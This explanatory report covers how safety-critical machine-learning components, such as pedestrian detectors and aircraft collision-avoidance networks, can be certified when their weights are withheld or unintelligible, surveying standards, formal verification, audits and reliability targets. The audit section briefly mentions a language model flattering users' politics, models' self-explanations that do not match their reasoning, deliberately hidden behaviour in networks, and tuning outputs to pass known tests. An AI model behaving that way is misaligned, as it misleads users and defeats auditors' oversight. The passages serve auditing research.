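# Certifying machine-learning components for life-safety use when their weights cannot be inspected

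## What does certification normally rest on, and what does a learned component take away?

Certification is the formal decision that a product meets its safety requirements. Regulators make this decision for cars, aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and may call it type approval, licensing or clearance. When a product contains software, certification has mostly relied on people reading the requirements and the code and checking that they match. This method works poorly for machine learning, because developers fit a learned component's behaviour to data instead of writing it as explicit rules. The behaviour is encoded in the weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network outputs for each input. The assessor (the regulator or independent engineer who judges the safety evidence) often cannot see the weights, and can learn little from them even when they are available.

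Suppose a car maker buys a pedestrian detector. It arrives as an encrypted file with a description of its interface. The detector takes in camera frames and outputs boxes drawn around people, and the emergency brake acts on those boxes. The car maker's engineers can run the file on the vehicle's own processor as often as they like, but they cannot open it. This is plausible. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 people at five companies in the Swedish car industry, and describes car makers that rely heavily on suppliers and struggle to tell them what training data they need. The hardware exists too. STMicroelectronics documents a chip that protects intellectual property by decrypting a network's weights only as it fetches them from memory. The makers of OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained networks on devices, offer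 similar advice.

### What "cannot be inspected" can mean

The encrypted file is a case of withheld weights. The car maker loses all evidence that depends on seeing inside the network, including mathematical proofs about its behaviour (formal verification) and the more efficient ways of searching for failures. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes one such search tool, which calculates how a network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then alters an ordinary image in the way most likely to make several similar networks disagree. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a road photograph but turned right, into the guardrail, when the photograph was slightly darkened. The calculation needs access to the weights and architecture (white-box access). Without it, the engineers are limited to black-box testing, in which they choose inputs and judge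 only the outputs. They still have a fixed copy of the network, so they can test it for months and then compare checksums to confirm that the cars on the production line carry the same file.

When a model runs on the supplier's servers, the certifier also loses access to a fixed copy. Anthropic describes this arrangement, in which a customer sends inputs to a cloud service and receives outputs. The supplier can replace the model between tests, limit the number of queries, and usually see the test inputs, so a secret test set usually stops being secret after its first use. A hospital that sends scans out for automated reading is in this position. The arrangement would not suit an emergency brake, which cannot wait for a distant server.

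Weights can also be available but unintelligible. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), written by engineers at the aviation company Xwing, observes that a network's trained parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them, yet nobody can directly understand them. An assessor can measure any part of such a network and compute anything about it, but no engineer can review a weight of 0.0317 and say that it ought to be 0.0290. This difficulty would remain even if a better contract got the car maker the decryption key. In all three situations the model is best called opaque, though the remedies differ.

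### How conventional software earns a certificate

The loss to assessors is clearest in aviation, because its software standard, DO-178C, lists the evidence item by item. An industry committee finished DO-178C in 2011, deliberately updating the 1992 version, DO-178B, rather than rewriting it (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate '78*). Older accounts of how the scheme works therefore still mostly hold.

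Certification begins outside the software, with hazard analysis. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the example of fire in a cargo hold. Engineers add an automatic system to detect and suppress fires, then must ask how that system might fail and what new hazards it brings. The worst consequence of a failure determines the software's level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and the level determines how much evidence is required. Under DO-178B, developers had to meet 66 objectives at Level A and 28 at Level D.

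Developers then write high-level requirements for what the software must do, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and write the code. They record links between requirements and code so that a reviewer can find the lines that implement any requirement and the reason for any line. A low-level requirement might be to set x to twice y. One programmer might write 2 * y and another y + y, and a reviewer can check either against the requirement and see that it is correct.

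Testers then write tests from the requirements. Code that no requirement mentions may never run during those tests, and it could do something nobody intended. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that structural coverage is used to find such code. Testers run the requirements-based tests and record which parts of the code executed. If any code did not run, they need to explain why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program. If the intended functions all work and all the code has run, testers can be more confident that the program has no unintended functions.

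How much of the code the tests must execute depends on the level. From Level C upward, every statement must run at least once, which is a weak requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues give a two-line program whose first line checks whether x is greater than 1 *and* y equals 0. A single well-chosen test runs every statement, and it would still do so if the programmer had typed *or* by mistake. From Level B, each decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "A or B", that takes three tests, with only A true, only B true, and neither true. A decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests, against 2ⁿ for every combination. With 36 inputs, that is 37 tests against about 69 billion, and at 100 tests a second the larger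 number would take nearly 22 years. Outside aviation, NASA's software handbook lists MC/DC rules in the car industry's ISO 26262 and the general standard IEC 61508.

### Where the chain breaks for a neural network

Engineers can still do hazard analysis for a learned pedestrian detector. They can work out that a missed pedestrian may die and that braking for nobody may cause a rear-end collision. They can also write a high-level requirement, for example that the detector must find any pedestrian within 50 metres. But nobody knows how to refine "pedestrian" into a statement about pixels. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe calls the missing statement an actionable specification, one precise enough to program from and to test against, and asks what would count as one for a hummingbird.

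Developers instead supply labelled examples, and the requirements become implicit in the data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that such a specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Even a single high-definition video frame consists of more than six million numbers. The data itself is also not well specified. Heyn and colleagues found that practitioners lacked common measures of how varied a dataset was and clear definitions of good labelling. Some learned components avoid this problem. Goodloe gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, which engineers already know how to build by conventional means, so they can state the right answer and check a network against it.

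A neural network's functions cannot be traced to particular lines of its code. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and, in a common design, passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A programmer can write that as a short loop that is easy to review. Retraining the network to find bicycles instead of people does not change the loop. It changes only the weights, which the training algorithm adjusts together and automatically. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) conclude that linking particular weights to particular functions is practically impossible. DO-178C has a category for data files that alter a program's behaviour without altering its code, such as configuration tables. But developers who use it must verify all the behaviour that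 results from the file, and Dmitriev and colleagues judge that impossible for a large network.

Structural coverage fails in a more deceptive way, because the network passes. The loop runs in full for every image. Its only notable decision is whether a neuron's sum is positive, and among thousands of neurons a single image will almost certainly produce both outcomes. That decision contains only one condition, so even MC/DC adds nothing. Pei and colleagues found that in most of the networks they tested, one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting activated neurons instead of lines of code. Goodloe considers that kind of measure not difficult to satisfy and not very meaningful. The reason seems to be that someone can read an unexecuted line of code and ask why it is there, but can't do the same with an inactive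 neuron.

How much a learned component takes away depends on the software level. Dmitriev and colleagues treated a trained network as a set of low-level requirements and went through the DO-178C objectives one by one. Objectives for low-level requirements apply only from Level C upward, so a network can comply with the standard as it stands at Level D. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a study of a network that reads airport signs, extended the analysis to Level C. It reports that tracing is practically infeasible there, that no relevant measure exists for how well tests cover the network's low-level requirements, and that statement coverage is unrepresentative. Existing rules thus admit networks where their failure matters least, which does not help certify a pedestrian detector.

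The aviation industry came to much the same view through a committee that the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up jointly in 2019. The committee's gap analysis appeared in April 2021 as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988. The European edition is EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). The committee's later slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarise the gap in three contrasts. Conventional engineering starts from written requirements, while machine learning starts from data. People design ordinary software so that others can follow and audit it, but a complex trained model is not directly understandable. Ordinary source code can also be traced to functional requirements, unlike a detailed design produced by a machine.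 Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* adds further concerns from the same analysis, including that gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour that conventional testing is poorly suited to find. The analysis concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

A network whose weights no longer change will ordinarily give the same output for the same input, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is therefore slightly off in partly blaming non-determinism, a common diagnosis. The link between the requirement and the behaviour, however, is statistical. The detector will treat the same image of a cyclist in a raincoat identically tonight and tomorrow, but the developers cannot derive beforehand whether that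 treatment is correct.

Rushby points out that conventional certification sets tolerable rates for hazards, but its software objectives all concern correctness. Assessors collect more evidence that the software is correct instead of measuring how often it fails. Building on earlier work by other researchers, Rushby explains that this evidence raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. That is at least a reasonable hope for a compact, heavily reviewed program, but not for learned perception systems, which the National Academies state will never be perfect. The assessor of a pedestrian detector knows in advance that it will sometimes miss people, and still has to establish how often and in what circumstances.

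### Arguing from use instead of from code

A checklist written for another technology gives the assessor little guidance. The usual alternative is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A standard like DO-178C leaves this argument implicit in the committee discussions that produced its objectives. A safety case has to spell out its claims, evidence and assumptions, and it can include kinds of evidence that no committee foresaw. That freedom also leaves room for bad arguments. Rushby recalls that an independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft found its safety case worthless.

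Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) insist in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety claim holds only for a particular system, role and setting. The "stated environment" is the approved set of conditions, which engineers call the operational domain (in the car industry, the operational design domain). If a car is approved only for motorways, by day, in good weather, something has to detect when fog comes down. The National Academies warn that if the fog detector is itself a learned component, its mistakes can let the car leave the domain without anyone knowing.

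The operational profile describes how often each kind of input within the operational domain occurs in real use, and a component's overall failure rate means little without it. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 50 at night (invented numbers). It misses about 2 in 1,000 overall in a fleet that meets 5% of its pedestrians at night, but almost 9 in 1,000 in a fleet of delivery vans that meets 40% of them at night, even though the network and the operational domain are the same. Hospitals have the same problem when they install an imaging model trained on a university hospital's patients and use it on a very different mix of patients.

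The way engineers measure failure also depends on whether a system runs continuously or only on demand. A lane-keeping system acts continuously, so they measure its failure rate, in failures per hour or per mile. A reactor's emergency shutdown system may sit idle for years and then has to work at once, so they measure its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when called on. The tests differ too. Engineers test a shutdown system by simulating emergencies, using the operational profile to choose which ones and in what proportions. They test a continuous system by accumulating hours of running, in which each moment depends on the ones before.

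The pedestrian detector falls into both categories. It processes every frame, but it needs to trigger the brake only when someone steps into the road. If that happens once in 5,000 hours of driving and the detector misses 1 such person in 100, it misses someone every 500,000 hours on average. Hard braking on an empty road can happen in any hour, so engineers measure it as a rate. Tuning the detector to catch more people generally makes it brake for more shadows, so an assessor who checks only the misses or only the false braking can approve a dangerous detector.

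Evidence to replace inspection can come from statistical testing of the component's outputs, prior evidence such as a record of earlier service, records of the training data and development process, and monitoring in service after approval. It can also come from a system architecture that contains the component's errors, for instance with a runtime monitor, a separate and usually simpler component that checks or limits the learned component's outputs.

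## If the assessor could read the weights, would that settle the matter?

If the supplier of the pedestrian detector hands over the decryption key, the car maker's engineers can try to prove that the detector behaves properly over a whole range of inputs. They can also search far more efficiently for inputs on which it fails, and look inside it for the reasons. These methods are useful, but the engineers can't use them to determine how often the detector will miss a pedestrian.

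### Proving a property instead of sampling it

Formal verification means proving by computer that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated region. Testing leaves untried inputs between the tested ones. A verifier writes the network's weights, the region and the condition that the property is false as equations and inequalities. If no set of values satisfies them all, the property holds throughout the region. Any set that does satisfy them contains an input on which the network breaks the property, called a counterexample.

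Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, two neurons and one output y. Both neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), the common design that replaces a negative sum with zero. One neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the output adds their results:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose x can take any value from −1 to 1, and the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The quick way is to bound each neuron separately. The sum entering each neuron lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and y must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that y stays at or below 1.5. It is loose because it includes the case where both neurons output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

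Splitting the region fixes this. When x is between 0 and 1, the neuron that receives −x outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the neuron that receives −x outputs at most 1 and the other outputs 0, so y is again at most 1. These two cases cover the region, so the proof is complete. If the engineers had required that y never exceed 0.8, splitting could not have proved it, because x = 0.9 is a counterexample.

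Splitting can also create too many cases to check. Each ReLU can be on or off, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any puzzle of a well-known hard kind, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of three-part conditions, into a question about a ReLU network. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore also solve all those puzzles quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. This result concerns the worst case. Real networks can be much easier to verify, and most of the skill in building a verifier is in avoiding splits.

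### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried their verifier on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first built the system as a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The networks that replaced the table take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds). It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

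The verifier proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. A property about distant, slower aircraft was harder to prove. It took about four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. In another case, the verifier found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations. The developers planned to correct it by retraining.

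Verification can be mathematically sound and still test the wrong requirement. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft was far away and slow, but the verifier found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, which may have been a turn.

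### How far verifiers scale now

The same queries have since become routine. In the 2025 round of an annual competition for these tools, three verifiers each settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of about two minutes per query (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

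A network's size alone is less of a barrier to verification than it was. Levy and Perl (2026), who favour statistical certificates that need no weights, write in *Bounding the Black Box* that exact verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. Results from the 2025 verification competition don't support so general a limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 queries about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those queries let only a single pixel vary. The same tool settled just 125 of 200 queries about two vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The tool's own developers had proposed this second set of queries and removed the easy ones beforehand. The range of inputs a query covers and the network's design evidently matter at least as much as the number of weights.

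The 2026 results are better still. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. A team at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, which settled 3,108, in two months using an AI coding tool.

An assessor who accepts a proof also has to trust the program that produced it. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

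Rounding also causes trouble, because many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact while processors round. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. A proof obtained on a workstation therefore may not hold on the processor in the car. Accordingly, the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists evidence about the trained network separately from evidence about the executable program made from it.

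Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network trained this way labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the label stays correct if every colour value shifts by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. When the same design was trained to withstand shifts of up to 8, it labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove the labels stay correct for 35.5%. Even shifts of up to 8 are small compared with the changes that dusk or a dirty lens makes to a picture.

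### What the proof would have to be about

The ACAS Xu engineers could write useful properties because the inputs were physical quantities. They could define "the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left" in terms of distance, angle and speed. With a camera image, the inputs are only pixel values, and verification runs into the specification problem because there is no formula for the requirement that matters.

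Engineers instead prove local robustness, which means that inputs close to a known one get the same answer. The competition's own object detector is an example. It is a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Each query tests whether at least one box will still mark the same object in a photograph when the pixel values change slightly. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of 72 queries. Local robustness is a good property to have, but each proof covers only slight changes to an image for which somebody already knows the right answer. A proof about the photographs in the test set will not reveal whether the detector overlooks a cyclist in a raincoat.

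"Close" also has an awkward meaning here, because a pedestrian's single step to the left may completely change thousands of pixel values while the scene stays nearly the same to a driver. Another competition benchmark does vary something physical, the position of an indoor robot's camera, but only by tiny amounts, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

Some researchers avoid working directly with pixels by connecting a second network that draws the images. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark built around a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera pictures. The benchmark's designers attached a generator that draws these pictures from the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then work with positions and headings, much as it did for ACAS Xu. This is ingenious, but the proof covers only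 the pictures that the generator can draw, and the generator is itself a learned component. If it never learned to draw wet tarmac at sunset, for example, the proof does not cover those conditions.

To prove that a network detects pedestrians, engineers would need a definition of every pixel pattern that shows a pedestrian. If they had one, they could program the detector from it instead of training a network. Neither access to the weights nor a better verifier can supply that definition.

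Even where good properties exist, satisfying them may not make the system safe. The ten ACAS Xu properties concern advisories. Whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids a collision also depends on how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

### Looking inside for signs of trouble

If nobody can state the requirement, an assessor might try to judge the network by its internals. The simplest way is to measure neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues proposed as the share of neurons that the tests activate. The two-neuron network above shows that full coverage doesn't guarantee correct outputs. Suppose its developers had wanted it to compute the square of x, and they test it at x = 1 and x = −1. It correctly outputs 1 both times, and the two tests together activate both neurons, so coverage is 100%. But at x = 0.5 it outputs 0.5 instead of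 0.25, and it is wrong at every other point between −1 and 1 except zero. Agogino and colleagues do list coverage as evidence, but their example is how well the inputs and data cover the requirements, which is more useful to measure.

Interpretability methods try to work out what a network's internal activity represents. One common technique trains a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a particular fact from that activity. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the example of a language model that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor who sees only the outputs can collect conversations and look for signs of flattery. Access to the internals lets the auditor test whether any classifier could tell from the model's activity if the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If none could, that would be stronger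 evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics.

A hospital could use the same idea on a scan reader by checking whether the network registers which scanner produced an image. If it does, it may have learned that one scanner is in the ward with the sickest patients. But a probe tests only for what somebody thought to look for. The network may not use the scanner's identity even if a probe finds it, and a better probe might find it where the first one didn't. Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect and describe thorough analysis of large networks as an open challenge, though they cite several cases in which internal analysis led researchers to a real flaw. Internal analysis is therefore a good way to look for faults, but the faults it finds don't establish a failure rate, and finding none is weak evidence that there are none.

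In medicine, explanations can do harm by reassuring people. Software that flags a possible tumour on a chest scan might also shade the part of the image that most influenced the result. A doctor who sees the shading over a suspicious patch feels more confident, but the shading only marks a location. It would look the same if the network had mistaken a harmless scar there for a tumour. Casper and colleagues report that methods which build explanations by altering inputs and watching the outputs are frequently misleading, and that language models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to match how they reached them. Access to the internals allows better methods, but even an accurate explanation of how the network reached its answer does not show that the answer is right.

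Inspection can also miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a network.

### The case for demanding access anyway

Even so, Casper and colleagues make a strong case that access to the weights is worth fighting for. Black-box tests can show that failures exist, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can show that failures are absent. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and a reasonable guess will overlook rare failures.

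Access to the weights takes much of the guesswork out of searching for inputs that cause failures. With an image network, an auditor can calculate the most damaging change to the pixels, as Pei and colleagues did to find the darkened road photograph. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks make the same calculation indirectly. Some estimate it from large numbers of queries, while others perform it on a different network whose weights are public and rely on the result transferring. The direct search is therefore a harder test for a detector to pass.

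They also argue that a developer who knows the black-box tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only final outputs cannot study the parts of a system separately. In the car, for example, a filter that discards doubtful boxes might be hiding a poor detector or spoiling a good one. Finding the faulty part also makes a proper repair possible, whereas black-box results mostly let developers retrain on the failures they happen to have found. A weak audit can be worse than none if it leads people to trust a system more than they should.

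Suppliers usually object that their weights are trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the supplier's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. An assessor may still have no legal right to insist on either arrangement.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, whatever goes on inside it. It also describes black-box results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. For a safety certificate, that guarantee holds only if the tested copy is the one in the product and the test inputs resemble those it will receive in use.

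These positions conflict less than the titles suggest, partly because the authors are concerned with different kinds of failure. Casper and colleagues write largely about powerful general-purpose models, whose users may try to make them misbehave. In that setting, one failure that a user can trigger may be enough to cause harm, so a stronger search for failures is the better test. Certifiers of cars and aircraft usually treat failures as chance events and ask how often they occur. A calculated worst-case image shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen on the road. The assessor of the pedestrian detector should still want that image, because it may point to a condition, such as low sun, that the ordinary tests left out.

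### What is lost, and what would be missing anyway

Without the weights, the car maker cannot prove local robustness, search efficiently for failures, or probe the network's internals, and it loses much of its ability to trace a failure to its cause. For a small network with physical inputs, like those in ACAS Xu, this is a serious loss because the proofs come close to establishing what the assessor wants to know. For a camera-based detector, the proofs matter less, and the efficient search for failures is probably the greatest loss. The supplier can make up for some of this by running the analyses and handing over the results, though the car maker then has to trust the supplier's account of them.

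Reading the weights would leave other gaps. The weights contain no definition of a pedestrian and no record of who labelled the training images, how carefully, or which conditions the developers left out. Casper and colleagues call access to such information "outside-the-box" access, and a supplier can provide it while keeping the weights secret. They regard both this access and access to the weights as "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit. Agogino and colleagues likewise place formal methods in a long list alongside requirements, data, measured performance and integration into the aircraft, and they leave open how much evidence is enough.

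An assessor also cannot learn from the weights how often the car will meet a child in the rain. Even a proof needs that kind of information to support a claim about safety. When a verifier proves robustness for 66% of 10,000 test images, each proof is exact, but the 66% describes only that sample. Whether the percentage would be the same on the road depends on how closely the test images resemble what the car's cameras see there.

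## How reliable must the component be, and where do the numbers come from?

To approve a detector that sometimes misses people, an assessor must set a limit on how often it may miss them. This limit, called the reliability target, is the highest failure rate or probability of failure on demand that the safety argument allows. The best-known target comes from aviation and began as a rough estimate.

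### One in a billion

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, classifies each "failure condition" by its worst effects and limits its probability per flight hour accordingly. The limit is about 10⁻⁵, or once in 100,000 hours, for a major condition, which might cause passengers physical distress. It is about 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, which might kill a few people, and about 10⁻⁹, or once in a billion hours, for a catastrophic condition, which would kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft.

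British officials laid the basis for the last figure while certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left systems a total of one per ten million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which was impractical. The officials instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

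10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Europe's regulators conceded in the JAA's *System Design and Analysis* that the figure of 100 was arbitrary. The International Federation of Airworthiness illustrates the starting point of one accident per million hours by noting that a person who reaches age 100 has lived about 876,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is not absurdly strict. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a failure at that rate has about a 0.1 chance of ever happening. This figure implies about 3,300 flight hours per aircraft per year, or 100 million hours in all. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average.

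The FAA stresses that the figure is not a target accident rate. Meeting it is also not enough, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. Under that rule, an aircraft could not rely on one neural network alone to prevent a crash, whatever the network's test results.

### Targets in the other industries

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, divides required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the bands:

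| Level | Continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Rare demands: probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The numbers in the right-hand column are much larger because an on-demand system does harm only if it fails during an emergency. Suppose a reactor needs its shutdown system once a year and the system fails 1 in every 10,000 times it is needed. A year has 8,760 hours, so the system fails when needed about 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is the edge of the SIL 4 band in the other column.

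European nuclear regulators have agreed to treat with extreme caution any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, even though that scale goes lower.

The car standard ISO 26262 has its own levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, based on how often a dangerous situation arises, how well the driver could control it and how badly it could injure someone. Texas Instruments (2020) lists the limits for random hardware faults as 10 FIT at ASIL D and 100 FIT at ASIL B and C. One FIT is one failure per billion hours (In Compliance Magazine), so the strictest limit is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. These limits cover only chips that break, so a detector's failure to notice a cyclist while every chip works does not count towards them.

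The reliability of the whole vehicle is usually compared with that of a human driver. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, or roughly one every three million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. Serious injuries are far more common. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) counts 19,980 crashes with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres driven on German motorways in 2019, or about one every 130,000 hours at 100 km/h.

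Most medical devices have no failure-rate target. Regulators instead weigh a device's benefits against its risks, because a patient is already in danger before the device is switched on and withholding it can also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could lower the risk, partly by operating where a surgeon could not. A single hourly failure rate could not account for these benefits, or for the different harms that errors cause. For example, a scan reader that misses a tumour does a different kind of harm from one that sends a healthy person for a biopsy, and how much harm depends on the disease and on what the doctors do next.

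### Why software gets a level of rigour and no number

Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure by testing many copies of a part and counting the failures. Software does not wear out, but if it fails in a particular set of circumstances, every copy will fail whenever those exact circumstances recur. Europe's regulators wrote in the JAA guidance that nobody can feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors left in finished software. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by running the program would take billions of hours.

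The standards therefore give software only a level of rigour, such as DO-178C's Levels A to E. Daniels and Tudor quote DO-178C's warning that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate. Even where a standard starts from a number, engineers mostly use it to choose methods. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in slow motorway traffic. The paper explains that engineers round the permitted failure rate to a power of ten, read off the integrity level, and apply the development methods prescribed for that level. Past projects suggest that the methods work, but there is no broadly accepted way to confirm the rate statistically.

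Some engineers think it is wrong to assign software a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. Littlewood and Strigini argue instead that exempting software is unreasonable if the rest of a safety argument uses numbers. The inputs that trigger a fault arrive unpredictably, so it makes sense to ask how often they arrive.

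Leaving the number out can also mislead engineers about the rest of the system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup's failure rate is 10⁻² and C's is 10⁻⁵. Analysts commonly give the program an implausibly small rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the only part worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴. That is ten times C's rate, so the money should go to improving that pair instead.

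Developers cannot expect to remove every error from a learned component, so a rigorous development process can no longer stand in for a numerical reliability target. Under ISO 26262, developers should resolve each error they find, an approach that Werling and colleagues consider unsuitable for perception systems. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's guidance on AI, takes the component's allowable error rate as given. Werling and colleagues find that the existing standards do not explain how to work out that rate for a self-driving car.

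Daniels and Tudor's objection still applies to such a rate. A detector tested from March to October may have an excellent record even though it was never tested in snow.

### From the whole vehicle to a single image

Suppose a regulator allows a car one severe collision per million hours, the lower end of what Oboril and colleagues consider a good target. Engineers divide this allowance of 10⁻⁶ per hour among everything that could cause such a collision, including missed pedestrians, missed vehicles, needless braking and faulty steering. No formula determines the shares. Suppose the engineers assign a tenth, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, to missed pedestrians.

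If the camera delivers ten images a second, the detector processes 36,000 an hour. Dividing the hourly share by 36,000 would set an unachievable and needlessly strict limit of one miss in 360 billion images. Most images show nobody in the car's path, and a single missed image seldom matters because another arrives a tenth of a second later.

Werling and colleagues begin with the dangerous encounter instead:

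injuries per hour = encounters per hour × chance that the system fails × chance of a collision × chance of injury

In the earlier example, someone steps into the road once in 5,000 hours. If every miss led to a severe injury, the detector could miss at most 10⁻⁷ × 5,000 of these people, which is 1 in 2,000. The detector missed 1 in 100, so its miss rate is 20 times too high.

The engineers must then decide how many missed images count as missing a person. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, treats an encounter as dangerous if the detector fails in at least 14 of up to 55 images. If misses are independent from one image to the next, the detector could miss 9% of images and still miss fewer than 1 person in 2,000. But a dark raincoat that hides someone in one image may hide them in all 55. If misses always repeat like this, the detector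 misses the same share of people as of images, so it can miss only 0.05% of images to meet the same target. Successive images of one person look very alike, so the stricter figure is probably closer. Engineers therefore need to measure how misses cluster before they can use an error rate per image to estimate how many people the detector will miss.

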